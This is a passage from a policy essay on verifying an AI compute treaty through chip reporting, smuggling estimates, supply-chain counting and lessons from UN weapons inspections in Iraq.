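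An owner who knew these rules could keep 4% of the cluster, or 800 chips, off the network. At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second each, those chips would take 36 days to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, but the owner would have to show them to inspectors after 14 days. The owner could avoid this by swapping them for other chips every 13 days, but each chip's running total would reveal the extra work when it reconnected.

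Owners could also report working chips as broken. If 2% of enrolled chips broke each year, owners would write off 19,000, almost enough for another large cluster. The treaty should therefore require owners to keep any chips they report as broken until inspectors have checked them.

### Chips that never report

The other 50,000 chips in this example are more dangerous than the 9,500 silent ones. The inspectorate would not expect reports from them, so they would never trigger an alarm, and together they could reach the MIRI draft's limit in about 14 hours. UNMOVIC found that Iraq often avoided using equipment that had a camera pointed at it, and a government could similarly keep its secret work off registered chips.

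Smuggling cases give some idea of how many chips an inspectorate might miss. CSET wrote in September 2026 that the exact number of diverted chips was unknown. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a Florida case in which prosecutors said a front company had helped send 400 of NVIDIA's older A100 chips to China. AI Frontiers, citing Bloomberg, reports that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million were smuggled to Russia within six months.

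The largest of these cases is the alleged Super Micro scheme, which prosecutors value at $2.5 billion, according to Gerut. The company's co-founder has pleaded not guilty. At the price in the Russian case, about $37,500 a chip, that sum would buy roughly 67,000 chips. This figure is rough because a server's price includes other parts and some of the servers may never have reached China.

| Case | Chips | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations together |
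|---|---|---|
| Florida front company | 400 | About seven months |
| Sales to Russia | More than 8,000 | Less than four days |
| Alleged Super Micro scheme | Perhaps 67,000 | About 10 hours |

These times are based on the same speed per chip as before, except that the A100s are about a third as fast. A blind spot of 50,000 chips therefore seems plausible. The owners would still have to gather the chips in one place or connect them well enough to train one model.

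Smuggled chips might not stay hidden under a treaty. China could let companies register their smuggled chips, and the United States could agree not to punish the buyers. Many owners might register, since they could then use the chips openly.

Chips made in secret could be a bigger problem. CSIS says that the Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips by ordering them from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies, without having to divert any from a lawful data centre. Huawei would also have little reason to make its chips report to a foreign body unless a treaty required it.

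Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips and their supply chain instead of hoping to detect secret data centres. They point out that the supply chain is narrow, and that developers may increasingly be able to train one model across many small sites. TSMC made more than 90% of the world's advanced chips in 2023, according to CSIS, so inspectors could count most new chips as they left one company's factories. The number to look for would be

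missing chips = chips made − chips registered − chips confirmed destroyed.

UNSCOM used a similar method. From 1996, both Iraq and its foreign suppliers had to report shipments of certain equipment, so inspectors could compare the two accounts. Purchase records also revealed that Iraq had bought large quantities of ingredients for the nerve agent VX. This is good evidence that trade records can reveal hidden work without help from spies, although UNMOVIC says private companies often withheld information.

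Items can appear to be missing even when nobody has cheated. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that inspectors subtracted the weapons Iraq had used or destroyed from those it had declared, and grew suspicious when the figures did not match. He had thought the Iraqis were very good bookkeepers, but they had hurriedly buried some material at the end of the Gulf War without recording all of it. If chip factories and owners misrecorded 1% of a million chips, 10,000 could appear to be missing even though nobody had hidden any.

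The count would also leave out factories the inspectorate did not know about. These might be easier to find than data centres, because an advanced chip factory is very large and needs specialised machines from a few suppliers. But the evidence would come from satellites, informants or the suppliers rather than from chips.

Remote rental creates a different blind spot, because the chips may be registered and reporting correctly. Suppose a developer uses three shell companies to rent clusters in Malaysia, Brazil and Norway, and each cluster does 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations on the same model. Each job is below the MIRI draft's limit, but together they exceed it by a fifth. The chip reports would show three separate, lawful jobs. To connect them, inspectors would need customer and payment records from the cloud companies, and perhaps a tip about who owned the shell companies.

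### Persuading other governments

In February 2003 US Secretary of State Colin Powell presented intelligence about Iraq's weapons to the Security Council. Other governments could not question the informants or examine the original sources. Later that month Russia and France, with China's support, replied that there was no evidence Iraq had illicit weapons.

A signed chip record is easier to share than intelligence. Any government that receives the record can check the signature itself, much as members of the nuclear test ban treaty can examine the same seismic readings. The accuser does not have to reveal an informant or the quality of its satellites, and the accused government can use the same record to defend itself.

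Most governments would see detailed records only after a formal dispute, and many would need help to interpret them. Governments that agreed on the facts might still disagree about what to do.

### Does the dependence only move?

Critics could object that the inspectorate would still depend on powerful states, relying less on those with satellites and spies but more on those that design and make chips. The United States is in both groups. Scher and Thiergart note that concentrating AI chips in fewer countries would make monitoring easier, because fewer governments would have to take part. That concentration would also give each of those governments more power over the inspectorate.

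A government can get access to hardware before it reaches the customer. Boston Global Forum's *Trump’s Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI chips. They were looking for smugglers. A government with that access could also try to alter the chips, though the trackers are not evidence that any were altered.

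The main reply is that everyone can check signed data, while most governments have to take intelligence on trust. This is a good reply to the fear that somebody will alter a report after the chip has signed it, but not to the fear that the chip's maker, which may also control the root of trust, built the chip to give false readings.

Dependence on a chip maker is still easier to manage in one respect than dependence on a government's intelligence. A government can decide case by case what to share and when. The IAEA, for example, waited 47 days for the Niger documents. A chip maker has to build in any hidden function before it knows which cluster will matter, and inspectors can take chips apart years later to look for it. Firmware updates would give the chip maker later chances to add one, unless the inspectorate had to approve them.

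A hidden function in the chips could falsify reports from millions of them, while a false intelligence tip misleads inspectors about one site. The danger is greatest in the United States and China, because their companies can design the chips that report on their countries' compliance.

The inspectorate should have some evidence from neither chip makers nor intelligence agencies. In 2003 UNMOVIC, the UN weapons inspectorate for Iraq, could buy satellite images that showed details as small as 60 centimetres. A chip inspectorate could also buy infrared images of large data centres. If the chips' compliance data showed them idle while the cooling system was giving off a lot of heat, inspectors would have a reason to visit even without a tip from a government.
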